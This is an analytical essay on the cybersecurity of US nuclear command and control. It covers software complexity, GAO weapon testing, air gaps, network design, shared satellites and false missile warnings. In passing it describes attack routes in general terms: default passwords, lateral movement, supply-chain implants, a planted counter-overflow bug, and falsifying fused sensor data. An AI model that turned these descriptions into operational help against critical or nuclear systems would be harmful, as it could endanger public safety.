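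The standard statement of the problem comes from Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, in his 1980 Turing Award lecture. A designer can make software "so simple that there are obviously no deficiencies" or "so complicated that there are no obvious deficiencies". Both programs may pass every test, but reviewers can see that the simple one is right, while they can say only that they found nothing wrong with the complicated one. *Security at Extreme Scales* (Grosse 2019), a paper on NC3 by a former head of security engineering at Google, also quotes Hoare's less famous next lines, which warn that the simple way is far more difficult. It requires people to compromise when their objectives conflict, and Hoare added that "no committee will ever do this until it is too late".

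### Counting interfaces and leftover flaws

An *interface* is the agreed form in which two components exchange data. Each of *n* components could have an interface with the *n* − 1 others. The product *n*(*n* − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible interfaces. Ten components have 45 possible interfaces and twenty have 190, so doubling the number of components more than quadruples the number of possible interfaces.

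Real designs use far fewer interfaces. If twenty components communicate only through a central switch, there are twenty interfaces. But the switch can carry a fault from any component to all the others, and a reviewer still has to confirm that no other connections exist. Two programs that never exchange a message may still affect each other through a shared memory chip or database.

Adding functions increases the number of possible configurations faster than the number of interfaces. A system with twenty functions that operators can switch on or off has 2²⁰ configurations, or just over a million, and each additional function of this kind doubles the number. Testers can try only a sample, so flaws can easily survive in the untested configurations.

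A hypothetical example shows how a program's size affects the number of flaws. Suppose programmers leave an average of one exploitable flaw in every 10,000 lines of code, and reviewers find 90 percent of them. A program of 100,000 lines would then average ten flaws before review and one after, while a program of 2 million lines would average 200 before and 20 after. If the flaws occur independently, the number left follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare events, and the chance that none remain is e^−λ, where λ is the average number left.

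| Lines of code | Average flaws before review | Average flaws after review | Chance of no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,800,000 | 180 | 18 | 1 in 66 million |
| 2,000,000 | 200 | 20 | 1 in 485 million |

Cutting the largest program by a tenth removes two flaws but leaves eighteen, and an attacker may need only one. Even halving the program barely helps, because the chance of having no flaws is substantial only when a program is very small. A designer therefore gains far more from putting the critical functions in a tiny core than from slightly trimming a large system.

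Better review could in principle achieve the same thing. To match the 100,000-line program's 37 percent, reviewers of the 2-million-line program would have to find 99.5 percent of its flaws instead of 90 percent, and the larger program is harder to read.

These figures assume an attacker who can find any flaw that exists. If the attacker has only a 5 percent chance of finding each flaw, the chance of a successful attack on the 2-million-line program falls to about 63 percent. Trimming a tenth of the code reduces this to 59 percent, and using the 100,000-line program instead reduces it to 5 percent.

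The assumption that flaws occur independently is also too simple. A programmer who misunderstands something tends to repeat the mistake, so flaws come in clusters, which makes a program with no flaws more likely. If the 20 remaining flaws came in groups of five, there would be four groups on average, and the chance of having none would be about 2 percent. That is much better than 1 in 485 million but still poor odds for a nuclear command system.

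The most important condition is that the core is actually small. A 10,000-line program that runs on an operating system of several million lines depends on all of that code, because a flaw in the operating system can give an attacker control of every program running on it. Grosse complains that typical applications have far too many such dependencies, and he would measure a system's size by its dependencies and number of authors as well as its lines of code. Few modern systems look small by that measure. Lin reports that the F-35 fighter, which is due to carry nuclear bombs for NATO, has at least 8 million lines of code. *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (Danzig 2015), a talk by a former secretary of the Navy, put Microsoft's operating system at 50 million.

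### What testers found in American weapons

The Pentagon's own tests are the best public evidence of how flaws get through. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), draws on reports of security tests that military teams ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons under development, and on interviews with officials from nine acquisition programmes. Nearly all the major weapons that reached operational testing in those years had vulnerabilities serious enough to endanger their missions.

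The testers mostly used simple methods. Two people got into one system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and others looked up default passwords on the internet that nobody had changed after installing the software. Testers also put a message on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. One team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing, and operators also missed a team that was deliberately "noisy". When testers rebooted another system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing, because unexplained crashes were normal.

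This evidence is alarming, but it bears on complexity only indirectly. GAO did not compare complicated weapons with simple ones, and a simple weapon can also have a default password. Many of these failures came from carelessness. In one case, the programme had corrected only one of twenty vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and testers used uncorrected ones to take control again. Officials said they had found a solution but had not implemented it, which they blamed on contractor error.

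GAO's findings about interfaces and repairs give the complexity argument better support. Experts and test officials told the auditors that programme offices generally had not understood how many ways information flowed in and out of their weapons. Some officials felt safe because their systems had no direct internet connection, but radio and radar receivers also take in data from outside. Officials from one programme said they were supposed to install security patches within 21 days, but fully testing a patch could take months because the system was so complex. During those months the flaw remains in the weapon, and the patch's release may have made it public.

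The tests probably understated the problem. Most lasted days or weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. Testers generally left out industrial control equipment and counterfeit parts, and in at least one case they could not attack the contractor's network. Some programme officials thought the tests were too harsh because the testers had more information about the system than an attacker would. Test organizations and the National Security Agency replied that real attackers have more time and money.

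The results are also old and mostly reflect weapons that the Pentagon designed before it began tightening its security policies in 2014. Developers may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service. GAO kept the weapons' names secret, so the review shows what American weapon developers could overlook but doesn't give a failure rate for NC3.

More testing would help, but *When Software Bugs Go Nuclear* (Epifanovskaya, 2022) argues that it cannot meet officials' one-in-a-billion standard for nuclear weapons accidents. If the standard applied to each use of a program, the 3/*n* rule of thumb for warning software would require about 3 billion clean tests, or 95 years at one test a second. Even then, the tests would only cover inputs like the ones tried, and an attacker looks for inputs that the testers missed.

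### Short programs can hide a fault

Hoare's remedy is simplicity, but a programming contest showed that simple code can still be malicious. The Underhanded C Contest challenges people to write source code, the human-readable form of a program, that looks innocent but secretly misbehaves. In 2015 its organizer, the engineer Scott Craver, ran it with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to prevent nuclear and other catastrophic attacks. The subject was equipment for checking a future disarmament treaty. According to NTI's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, entrants had to solve a simple data-processing problem while hiding a malicious function in the code. The criteria included brevity, readability and plausible deniability, meaning that the fault had to look like an honest mistake if anyone found it.

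Linus Åkesson won $1,000 for code that Craver described as "completely innocent, simple, short and readable". Under conditions that a cheating state could arrange, the code could make an inspector accept a fake warhead as real. The state could then claim to have dismantled a weapon it had kept.

Suppose a readable program stores a radiation detector's count in a variable that holds numbers only up to 65,535. The next count resets the variable to zero, so an intensely radioactive object can appear to emit almost nothing. No line of the program looks wrong, so to find the flaw a reviewer has to know the size of the variable, imagine an unusually high count and connect the two. The program's author can exploit the flaw just by arranging for a high count to occur.

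The contest result doesn't show how often reviewers would catch such tricks, because the judges choose the cleverest entry. It also concerns informal review, and a mathematical proof of correctness would be a much harder test to pass. But the contest does show that the calculation of leftover flaws fails to account for planted ones. Accidental flaws become rarer as a program shrinks, because programmers have fewer lines in which to make them, but a saboteur needs only one flaw in a program of any length. If reviewers miss one flaw in ten, a planted flaw has a 10 percent chance of surviving in either a 10,000-line core or the 2-million-line program. Reviewers would probably search the smaller program more thoroughly, which is still a good reason to keep it small.

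Reading the source code also does not check the software tools and hardware that the program depends on. A compiler or a chip can change what a program does without changing its source. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), who study how to authenticate treaty-verification equipment, stress that inspectors must establish that both the hardware and the software work as intended and are free of tampering.

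Grosse ran into this problem with a workstation whose maker publishes the design of its circuit board. He planned to use image-recognition software to compare a photograph of his board with the published layout. Looking at the pictures, he realized an attacker could swap two plug-in chips or use a switch on the board to overwrite their contents. He concluded there was little point in looking for fancier attacks yet.

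Sandia has long had specialists working on such problems. James Gosler, who spent more than three decades there in cyber and nuclear weapon posts, created and led its Vulnerability Assessments Program, according to APL (2023), the Johns Hopkins laboratory he later joined. The field still depends heavily on individual skill. Purdue's *Spafford to chair external board for $45M Sandia Labs digital assurance campaign* describes a research programme that aims to turn "expert-dependent pockets of excellence" into a rigorous discipline for nuclear weapons, satellites and other systems whose failure would have severe consequences. Experts can find flaws in a particular device, but they do not yet have a dependable general method for showing that a complex device has none.

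### How much complexity explains

Grosse calls complexity the enemy of security, as Lin and most security analysts do, but he also describes the strongest counterexample, Gmail and Google's associated products, which run on about 2 billion lines of code. At the invented rates used above, that much code would contain 20,000 exploitable flaws after review. Skilled attackers constantly try to break in, yet as far as Grosse knew in 2019, attacks on the infrastructure itself had led to almost no loss of data in recent years. Thieves had more success tricking users into revealing their passwords.

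Part of the explanation is that outsiders can't reach most flaws, and several layers of defence protect the ones that matter. Google also has security reviewers, automated tools that look for flaws, teams that attack its systems and programmers who quickly repair what they find. Grosse also credits "a lot of good luck" and admits that the success might partly be an illusion, since the best attackers may have gone unnoticed. Still, a very complex system can apparently be fairly secure if its owner spends enough on security and repairs flaws quickly.

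That is little reassurance for nuclear command. Google can fix a flaw soon after someone finds it, whereas a weapons programme may need months to test a patch. Google also learns from constant attacks where its defences are weak, but a command system may not face a determined attack until the crisis it was built for. Grosse points out that such a system gets no second chance to clean up and try again. He also argues that other governments need to be able to check that it is secure, and that a good record so far would not persuade a sceptic. But he thinks sensors and the software that merges their data are inherently complex, so he would save radical simplicity for leaders' communications and the orders they send.

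Perrow (2008), a sociologist known for studying accidents in complex systems, raises a different objection in a draft titled *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*. He accepts that faulty code is everywhere but thinks that errors in specification and management do much more damage in most systems. A specification describes what a program should do, and a programmer can follow a bad one exactly and still produce a faulty program. The unchanged passwords and forgotten repairs that GAO found fit his view of management quite well.

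Perrow's objection is stronger against counting lines of code than against Lin's argument about functions. Whether a crew should obey the recall or the retargeting order is a matter of specification, but the question arises only because the aircraft can receive both. Added functions create more such questions and give managers more passwords, updates and suppliers to track. But if Perrow is right, a very small program with a careless specification could be worse than a larger one with a good specification.

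Danzig also argues that faulty code is most dangerous in an integrated architecture, where a failure can spread, and less dangerous in separate modules. By that reasoning, the modular design that the Air Force wants for its next command aircraft should help. But the design is also meant to be open to later additions, and Danzig thinks this kind of extensibility compounds complexity because designers have to allow for software from other suppliers and for systems that do not exist yet. A modular open design can therefore contain faults better but also make it easier to install faulty components. Which effect is larger depends on how strictly the interfaces limit what a new component can do.

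*A Rubicon*, Geer's essay on the national security risks of digital dependence, explains that complexity can be worse than the sum of its flaws because it hides how parts of a system depend on each other. Geer argues that old manual procedures seldom failed for the same reason as one another, but programs often do because they share components. Engineers call it a *common-mode failure* when one fault disables or corrupts several supposedly independent safeguards together.

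If two independent checks on a launch message each fail once in 1,000 cases, they fail together once in a million. But if both use the same decoding software, and a fault in that software defeats both checks once in 10,000 cases, they fail together about a hundred times as often. A reviewer who examines each check separately might never notice this. An intelligent attacker makes the problem worse, because two copies of the same program have the same flaw. Geer recommends backups that do the job by a different mechanism.

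Geer also cites research suggesting that vulnerability depends on more than size. Ozment and Schechter found that code can lose vulnerabilities over the years if both the code and the people overseeing it stay stable. This favours the old NC3 equipment, whose operators have had decades to fix its problems. Lin makes the same point and adds that systems are most vulnerable when they are new. Regularly adding functions can keep code from becoming stable.

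Mature commercial software has already had many of its flaws removed by other people, but reusing it can still do more harm than good. Clark and colleagues, whom Geer also cites, found that attackers' familiarity with widely reused code helps them find the remaining flaws sooner. Complexity is thus a good reason to expect trouble, but it isn't enough to determine which of two systems is safer. A million stable lines of code with narrow interfaces might well be safer than 200,000 new lines that share half their components with an office network.

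### Why users want more functions and fewer safeguards

Users ask for functions that help them do their jobs, and Lin thinks they will always want more. They want systems that are faster and easier to use, offer more options, accept more kinds of data and work with other systems. Almost all users value security only because it keeps these functions available during an attack.

Each request also seems to add little risk. At the invented rates, a function that takes 20,000 lines adds an average of 0.2 flaws after review. Adding it to the 100,000-line program lowers the chance of having no flaw from 37 percent to 30 percent, which a commander might gladly accept in return for damage reports from bombers. Ten such requests may each be sensible, but together they expand the program to 300,000 lines and lower the chance to 5 percent.

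The Pentagon's procedures used to encourage programmes to put functionality ahead of security. Each weapon programme has a list of key performance parameters, which are the capabilities the weapon must have. Until 2015, the main policy did not require this list to cover survival under cyberattack. Test agencies told GAO that before about 2014 some programme offices tried to avoid security assessments by arguing that they had no security requirements to meet. The Pentagon has since changed its policies on both points, but Lin, writing after those changes, still expected functionality to take priority most of the time.

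In the early 2000s Microsoft took what Geer calls "a significant breather" from releasing new products to deal with its security problems, and started over where necessary. Geer considers this kind of pause the easiest remedy technically and the hardest politically. Microsoft could order its own programmers to stop, but the functions of a nuclear command system come from several armed services, a combatant command and the White House, so no single manager can easily stop the work.

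Safeguards can go unused for a similar reason. They tend to make systems clumsy, and Lin observes that users often disable or bypass them because they want to do their work well, not out of laziness. He thinks it very likely that some important databases in the nuclear enterprise are ordinary spreadsheet files on somebody's office computer, probably on a classified network but otherwise undefended. GAO describes an intrusion alarm that correctly detected the testers, but its operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red. Grosse recalls a project that made strong encryption much easier to use in Gmail. By the time it came out, the few people who cared enough had moved to another service, and most of the others did not think their email was worth any extra effort.

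Unlike ordinary email users, missile crews train constantly, work under a two-person rule, and know what they are guarding. Grosse imagines the users of his simplest systems as a few dozen people who care about security, and such a group may put up with a good deal of inconvenience. The same may not be true of the planners, technicians and contractors who supply the data the crews depend on.

Lin advises designing safeguards that cause less hassle, testing them on real users, and making them harder to bypass where security and convenience still conflict. In nuclear command, however, a safeguard that is hard to bypass could also block legitimate users in an emergency. Locking an account after three wrong passwords is reasonable on an office computer, but in a command post it could shut out a frightened officer who has mistyped a password while missiles are on their way.

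## What isolation protects, and what networks and shared systems give up

Isolation is one of the few safeguards that a tired or frightened user can't get wrong. Much of the old American command system has no connection to outside networks, so a hacker abroad has no network path into those parts. In February 2019 General Hyten told senators that the cyber threats to the system were "actually fairly minimal", and called this one of the great things about its age. According to the transcript from U.S. Strategic Command, he had not lost contact with the nuclear forces once in 27 months as commander. Defenders of the military's ordinary networks saw thousands or even millions of unidentified attempts to get in every day, some perhaps by people who were only curious, but much of the nuclear side was "closed off to the world".

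The unbroken contact shows that the system was reliable, but it doesn't show that the system was secure, because a spy who had got in would have wanted the lines to keep working. Hyten also admitted that he couldn't really explain the system's success, because it ran through fifty-year-old pathways and structures.

Lin agrees in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* that the threat to the old system is small, but he attributes this mostly to its wiring. Engineers have added new communications equipment over the past thirty years, and the system has stayed isolated because they connected the equipment to the old hardwired lines, each of which links only two points. If Lin is right that the wiring protects the system more than its age does, the Pentagon can buy new processors and radios and keep most of the isolation, as long as it keeps the wiring plan.

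In *On the Precipice*, a study of NC3 modernization, Hays (2026) accepts that analogue equipment is less exposed to some modern attacks, but sees a growing risk where old equipment meets new digital parts. Connecting a digital radio to an analogue line requires a converter, which contains software that an attacker may be able to corrupt or flood with traffic. Still, this risk arises at individual connections, which engineers can list.

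### From fixed circuits to a shared network

A point-to-point circuit connects only two pieces of equipment, so a launch centre at one end can receive messages over it only from the command post at the other. The messages need no address because the line has only one destination. An intruder in the command post's equipment could send false messages to that launch centre. To reach a second centre, the intruder would need another line or would have to make the first centre's equipment pass messages on, which that equipment may be unable to do. Radio links have less of this protection because anyone with a suitable transmitter can aim a signal at a receiver.

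In a network based on the internet protocol (IP), by contrast, the sending computer cuts a message into packets and labels each one with its own address and the destination's. A router reads each packet's destination and passes it to the next router, and two packets from the same message may take different routes. Unless someone has set up barriers, any machine can send packets to any address and can falsify the sender's address. Some IP networks, including ones the military runs, are closed off from the public internet. But an intruder who controls one machine on a closed network can search for others, try to exploit their flaws and continue from each one they take over. Security specialists call this *lateral movement*.

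Suppose a system has fifty stations, each with lines to three others. An intruder in one station can contact only those three directly. On an IP network without internal barriers, the intruder can contact all forty-nine others, and one of them may be a maintenance office with poor security. Network engineers can bring the number back down to three with firewalls, which block all traffic except what their rules allow. Encryption can also stop a corrupted router from reading or altering messages, although the router can still delay or discard them. These are good defences, but an intruder who steals an administrator's account can change a firewall's rules remotely, whereas connecting two stations that have no line between them requires someone to install a cable.

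The Pentagon has wanted to move to such a network for more than a decade. Haney (2014) told the Senate in written testimony, *Statement of Admiral C. D. Haney*, that STRATCOM was trying to replace its hardwired lines with an IP-based network for national command, control and communications. He thought the new system should withstand a diverse range of threats, serve several interdependent national missions, and give the president more time and room to decide, rather than just be a new version of the old one. It would also be the core of a broader national command system, so more connection was part of its purpose.

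Networks can make it easier to get a message through when links fail. US commanders already send launch orders over several routes, but somebody has to set up each route in advance, while routers can find a new path by themselves. Suppose a message has to cross two links, and each works 90 percent of the time during a war. The message gets through 81 percent of the time. With three independent routes like this, at least one works about 99.3 percent of the time.

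Independence matters as much for routes as it does for safeguards. If all the routers run the same software, and an attacker has a 2 percent chance of using a flaw in it to stop all three routes at once, the chance of total failure rises to about 2.7 percent. The network is still much less likely to fail than a single route, but about three quarters of the remaining risk comes from the shared software, and a fourth or fifth route would hardly help.

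A standard network also makes repair and monitoring easier. Lin describes the present system as a patchwork of custom-made solutions. On a standard network, technicians can swap in standard parts, install a correction on many machines at once, and watch traffic from one place for signs of an intruder. An isolated system is harder to watch, so intruders who do get in may stay longer. But a central monitoring system needs access to nearly everything, which makes it the most attractive target for an attacker.

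At the hearing where Haney presented his plan, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Strategic Command and U.S. Cyber Command* (2014), General Keith Alexander warned that intruders kept getting into American networks by very easy routes. Alexander, who led both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, was talking about military networks and critical infrastructure in general. He was not arguing against Haney, since his remedy was a better network with "a defensible architecture". But Haney wanted to adopt a kind of network that Alexander thought the country was protecting badly.

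The shift has been slow. One of the programmes Haney listed, a family of satellite terminals for command posts and aircraft, had fallen more than a decade behind schedule under its original contractor, according to a 2023 report to Congress that Hays and Mineiro cite. In 2021 Lin could still find few public details of the new architecture. But the direction seems clear enough. Lin quotes Werner Dahm, then chair of the Air Force's scientific advisory board, who expected new nuclear missiles and aircraft to be "much more like all systems today, network connected".

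### How air gaps leak

An *air gap*, the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world, is the strictest form of isolation. It is rarely complete, because a useful system needs repairs, new data and people to run it. Lin gives the example of computer-controlled machines that shape the high-explosive parts of warheads. The machines would have no direct internet connection, but somebody has to program them and supply design data. An attacker who corrupted the program or the data could make the parts slightly wrong, though inspectors would probably catch them. A command post also needs software and equipment from outside, such as updates on a disc or a technician's test set that was connected to another system the day before.

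A safeguard that works nearly every time can still fail once over a system's long service life. Suppose technicians bring 20 devices across the gap each month and one device in 5,000 carries something harmful. The chance of an infection is about 5 percent in any one year and about 76 percent over thirty years, which is not long for NC3 equipment. These rates are invented, and checking the devices would lower them.

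Much of an air gap's protection comes from making malware hard to control once it gets inside. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, reached computers with no internet connection, probably on USB drives. Its developers could not count on sending it instructions after that, so they had to program it in advance to recognize its target and act alone. An attacker in this position has to know the target well beforehand, can't easily correct a mistake, and may never learn whether the malware arrived. Few organizations can mount such an attack, but a rival nuclear state probably can.

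Isolation doesn't keep out insiders, who already have access. Lin considers a trusted employee who turns against the organization the hardest threat to deal with at the nuclear weapons laboratories, which have many safeguards against it. A disconnected weapon also needs physical protection, because someone who can reach it can attach a device directly.

Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020, intruders hid malicious code in an update to widely used network-monitoring software, and customers installed the update themselves. Hardware, too, can carry a fault into an isolated system. In 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for an hour because of one badly installed circuit card. That was an accident, and no outsider had touched the network, but it shows how much of the force one small part can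 affect. A saboteur at a supplier might hope to cause such a failure deliberately.

Networks thought to be isolated are sometimes connected. After the SolarWinds hack, the Department of Energy reported that the malware had reached only business networks, not the systems for its essential national security work. Lin doesn't say this was false, but he notes that many security specialists have learned from experience to doubt such statements. An office network and a control network may share a printer, a forgotten modem or a server that somebody connected for a weekend's work. People who believe the networks are separate also have less reason to look for intruders. Lin wants all operators to take the same precautions as if an adversary were already in the system, even though this is inconvenient and will usually seem unnecessary.

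Whether a system can be air-gapped depends on its functions. Technicians could carry maintenance records across an air gap once a day with little loss. Fused warning needs live data from hundreds of sensors, and carrying that data by disc would be too slow when missiles arrive in half an hour. Fused warning therefore requires a permanent connection.

### Sharing equipment with conventional forces

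*Entanglement* is the use of the same sensors, links or platforms for nuclear and conventional missions. It differs from other connections because an attack on one mission can disrupt the other without an intruder moving between machines. For example, jamming a satellite to cut off an army's radios also blocks any nuclear orders the satellite is carrying.

The United States already uses many of the same systems for nuclear and other missions. Lin points out that the infrared satellites that watch for intercontinental missiles also detect the shorter-range missiles used in conventional wars. Hays and Mineiro describe the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, which carry many nuclear command links, as serving high-priority forces on land, at sea and in the air. Some of the sensors that locate nuclear explosions are on GPS satellites, which much of the world uses for navigation. Sharing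 saves a lot of money, since a separate nuclear constellation would repeat much of the cost of the shared one. It also gives conventional commanders warnings and communication links they might not otherwise have.

Current plans extend sharing from satellites to networks. Joint All-Domain Command and Control is the Pentagon's concept for connecting the sensors and weapons of all the armed services in a single network. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarizes its strategy as three tasks, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and five lines of effort, the fourth of which is to integrate NC3. Hyten said in February 2020 that NC3 would operate in elements of the joint network and that each had to inform the other. A later version of the concept adds allies. The Air Force's part alone has more than 55 programmes and $21.5 billion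 in procurement, according to Hays and Mineiro.

Planners have a serious reason to connect nuclear and conventional networks. In a limited nuclear war, conventional forces would still be fighting, perhaps close to the targets. One of the questions on Harvey's list for the president is how the conventional war is going, and only the conventional networks carry the information needed to answer it. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review called for leaders to share information across their command systems and to integrate nuclear and conventional planning in case of a nuclear attack.

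The security risk depends partly on which way the data flow, and sending warnings to the army is much less risky than receiving information from it. Engineers can install a *data diode*, a device that physically passes data in one direction only. An outward diode lets nuclear planners warn conventional commanders to keep clear of an area without letting anything back in. Answering the president's question requires an inward diode, which would keep secrets from leaking out through that link but would still let in false reports and malicious files. Joint planning needs traffic in both directions, and using two diodes to carry it would recreate an ordinary connection.

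A joint network also enlarges the *attack surface*, the set of points where an attacker can try to enter or influence a system. Many more people, vehicles and contractors use conventional networks than nuclear ones, and forces in the field lose equipment to the enemy. Lin wants nuclear needs to take priority in any shared infrastructure, but he doubts that the armed services, which control most of the money, will give them priority. The joint network is also unsettled, so NC3 engineers who have to write a specification for the link can't yet be sure what they will be connecting to. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office was still recommending that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its investments in the network and measure its progress.

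### Hundreds of satellites, some of them commercial

Proposals often combine sharing systems with spreading them out, but the two have different effects. In 2017 Hyten called the existing warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets" and said that STRATCOM would not support buying more like them. The United States had planned only eight of these satellites and eventually launched six. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, later asked how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command and control were spread across 400.

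If an enemy must fire one missile at each satellite, it could need hundreds, and Saltzman's argument is very strong. But some attacks could disable many satellites at once. If all 400 run the same software, a single flaw might let an intruder disable the whole constellation, perhaps from a ground station. A nuclear explosion in space could also damage most of them. A report quoted by SpaceNews estimates that one high-altitude detonation would raise peak radiation in parts of the Earth's radiation belts by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Most or all satellites in low orbit without special protection would fail within weeks to months. Many might still carry the first orders of a war, but commanders could not rely on them through a long one. Hardening every satellite would help, but it would use up part of the savings that make large constellations attractive.

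Commercial satellites also raise the problem of who is in charge. The Pentagon is moving towards what it calls a hybrid architecture, in which government, allied and commercial satellites work together. Hays and Mineiro think the benefits are clear for most missions but write that the approach is "not necessarily optimal for NC3". The organizations that now buy many of the satellites do not specialize in nuclear surety, the Pentagon's term for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. Companies have the advantage that they may repair a software flaw in days where a weapons programme takes months. But they also have their own suppliers, foreign customers and staff, and NC3 officials would have to trust them or find a way not to need to.

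Sharing systems can also endanger civilian users. Shabbir (2026), in *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*, an opinion article for SpaceNews, writes that states developed older space systems to be secret, sovereign and insulated from outside influence. Robitzski (2026) summarizes the article's concern as the blurring of lines between civilian, commercial and military infrastructure. Most enemies would not use a missile on a satellite that carries only telephone calls, but they might if it also carried nuclear orders. Civilians could then lose telephone service because of an arrangement they had no say in.

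In January 2026, US Space Command invited commercial firms to a series of classified war games about nuclear threats in orbit (SatNews, 2026). The exercises were planned to run quarterly from March and would model how a nuclear weapon in space would affect commercial communications, imaging and navigation.

### Would sharing deter an attack or make it more dangerous?

Some analysts think that shared systems could restrain an attacker. In the simplest version of the argument, an adversary who knows a satellite carries nuclear orders may leave it alone, even in a conventional war, for fear that Washington will misread the attack. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) reviews related research on crises and cyberattacks. The researchers it covers have found little evidence that past cyber operations led to escalation, and they list the interdependence of civilian and military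 computer systems among the reasons for restraint.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "entanglement." The political scientist Joseph Nye, whom Schneider cites on the stabilizing side, uses it for ties between states, such as trade and shared networks, that mean an attack would also harm the attacker. China might hesitate to wreck a network its own exports depend on, but that dependence gives it no particular reason to spare a military satellite that carries both nuclear and conventional traffic.

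James Acton, a nuclear security expert, has made the best-known case that shared military systems are dangerous. In a conventional war, an adversary has good military reasons to attack the satellites and command posts that help American forces fight. If the same equipment serves the nuclear forces, officials in Washington may see such an attack as the start of an attempt to disarm them, even if the adversary intends no such thing. An American attack on an adversary's shared systems could be misread in the same way. Schneider cites Caitlin Talmadge's argument that intermingled command systems and weapons that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads raise this risk in a war between the United States and China. In its 2022 nuclear law, North Korea threatens a first strike if its leaders judge that a fatal attack on "important strategic objects" is coming.

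These positions are partly compatible, because deterrence depends on what the attacker believes before striking, while escalation depends on what the victim believes afterwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that sharing cuts the chance of an attack on the satellites during a war from 40 percent to 20 percent, but raises the chance that such an attack leads to nuclear use from 1 percent to 5 percent. The overall risk of nuclear use from such attacks then rises from 0.4 percent to 1 percent. With attacks half as likely, sharing would reduce the overall risk only if it less than doubled the chance that each one leads to nuclear use.

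Nobody knows the real figures. Past cyber operations are reassuring about cyberattacks in general, but they are weak evidence about the case that matters most, because there is no publicly known instance of one nuclear power disabling another's shared warning or command systems during a war. Deterrence also requires the adversary to know which satellites are shared and to care more about nuclear risk than about losing the conventional war. A government that keeps the list secret gets little deterrence but still faces most of the danger. Acton's argument rests on weaker assumptions, since commanders at war routinely attack communications and frightened officials routinely assume the worst.

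Schneider mostly sides with Acton, concluding that entanglement and complexity make inadvertent escalation and accidental use more likely. But Schneider also finds that highly centralized command or data-processing nodes, though efficient, can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. If so, Saltzman's 400 satellites could remove that incentive by spreading the system out, but add the risks of entanglement if they also carry the army's traffic. The Pentagon could in principle avoid both problems by buying many satellites for nuclear use alone, though the main objection is the price. A cheaper compromise would be to share most of the satellites but keep a few separate links to the submarines, so that a president who lost the shared system would have less reason to fear losing the ability to respond.

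## What an intrusion could do in a crisis

An intruder in a nuclear command system could create a false warning or stop a real one, block or delay an order, or send a false one. An intruder could also make a president fear losing the ability to respond, which may lead to a worse decision even if every weapon still works. No attacker is publicly known to have done any of these things to a nuclear command system. The evidence comes from accidents, wargames and reasoning about incentives, and most of it is American.

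### False and missing warnings

Corrupted data could lead a president to order retaliation for an attack that isn't happening. As the main check, officers compare the warning screen with current satellite and radar data before anyone recommends a launch.

That check worked in the training-tape alarm of November 1979. NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, writes that six minutes later satellite data had failed to confirm any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation. NORAD then prevented training tapes from running on the main system. It never fully explained the failure, and its commander later said that nobody could replicate exactly what had gone wrong (UPI, 2019).

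In June 1980 a failed computer chip caused more false warnings. The alarm on June 3 lasted about half an hour and led officers to convene a threat assessment conference. Engineers then modified the program to recognize the error, but the change did not catch it immediately when it recurred on June 6. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, records that some bomber crews scrambled and started their engines. Officers stopped the second alarm before it led to a conference. No attacker was involved in the 1979 or 1980 alarms.

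Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the automated parts of the warning system might occasionally produce misleading indications. But he saw "no chance" that anyone would take irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information, according to the memo that Time describes. An opinion article on the defence website Warrior Maven also calls talk of a near miss greatly exaggerated. It cites the Senate inquiry by Hart and Goldwater (1980). *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* found that officers had never convened a Missile Attack Conference, a more serious step than the one they took on June 3.

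The record supports Brown on both points. False events were still occurring in 1985, when GAO reviewed NORAD's repairs, and none of the alarms led to a launch. But his reassurance covers only ambiguous information. A failed chip produces errors that don't appear in the other sensors' readings, so officers can compare them, but an intruder would try to make the sensors' readings match.

Shared software would make that easier, just as it weakens two launch checks that use the same decoder. With the same invented rates, two independent sensors that each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000 would both do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If a fault in a shared program corrupts both on one day in 10,000, joint false alarms come about once in 27 years, and the fault causes about 99 percent of them. Making each sensor ten times more reliable would hardly change how often they occur.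 These figures assume the fault is accidental. An intruder who controlled it could choose the day, and would presumably choose one when leaders already expected an attack.

Schneider reaches a similar conclusion from the structure of modern networks. An attack on one sensor achieves little when there are many others, because software can discard a reading that doesn't match the rest. An attack on the centres that process all the readings is more dangerous. She thinks manipulating the data there is both more likely and more dangerous than shutting a centre down.

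An intruder with the same access could also hide a real attack. If the program discards the satellites' first detection of a launch, officers see no sign of the attack until radars detect the missiles. The president then loses some of the few minutes available for a decision, or learns of the attack only when the first warhead explodes. Officers can catch the missing warning only if they can still read the satellite data without the program.

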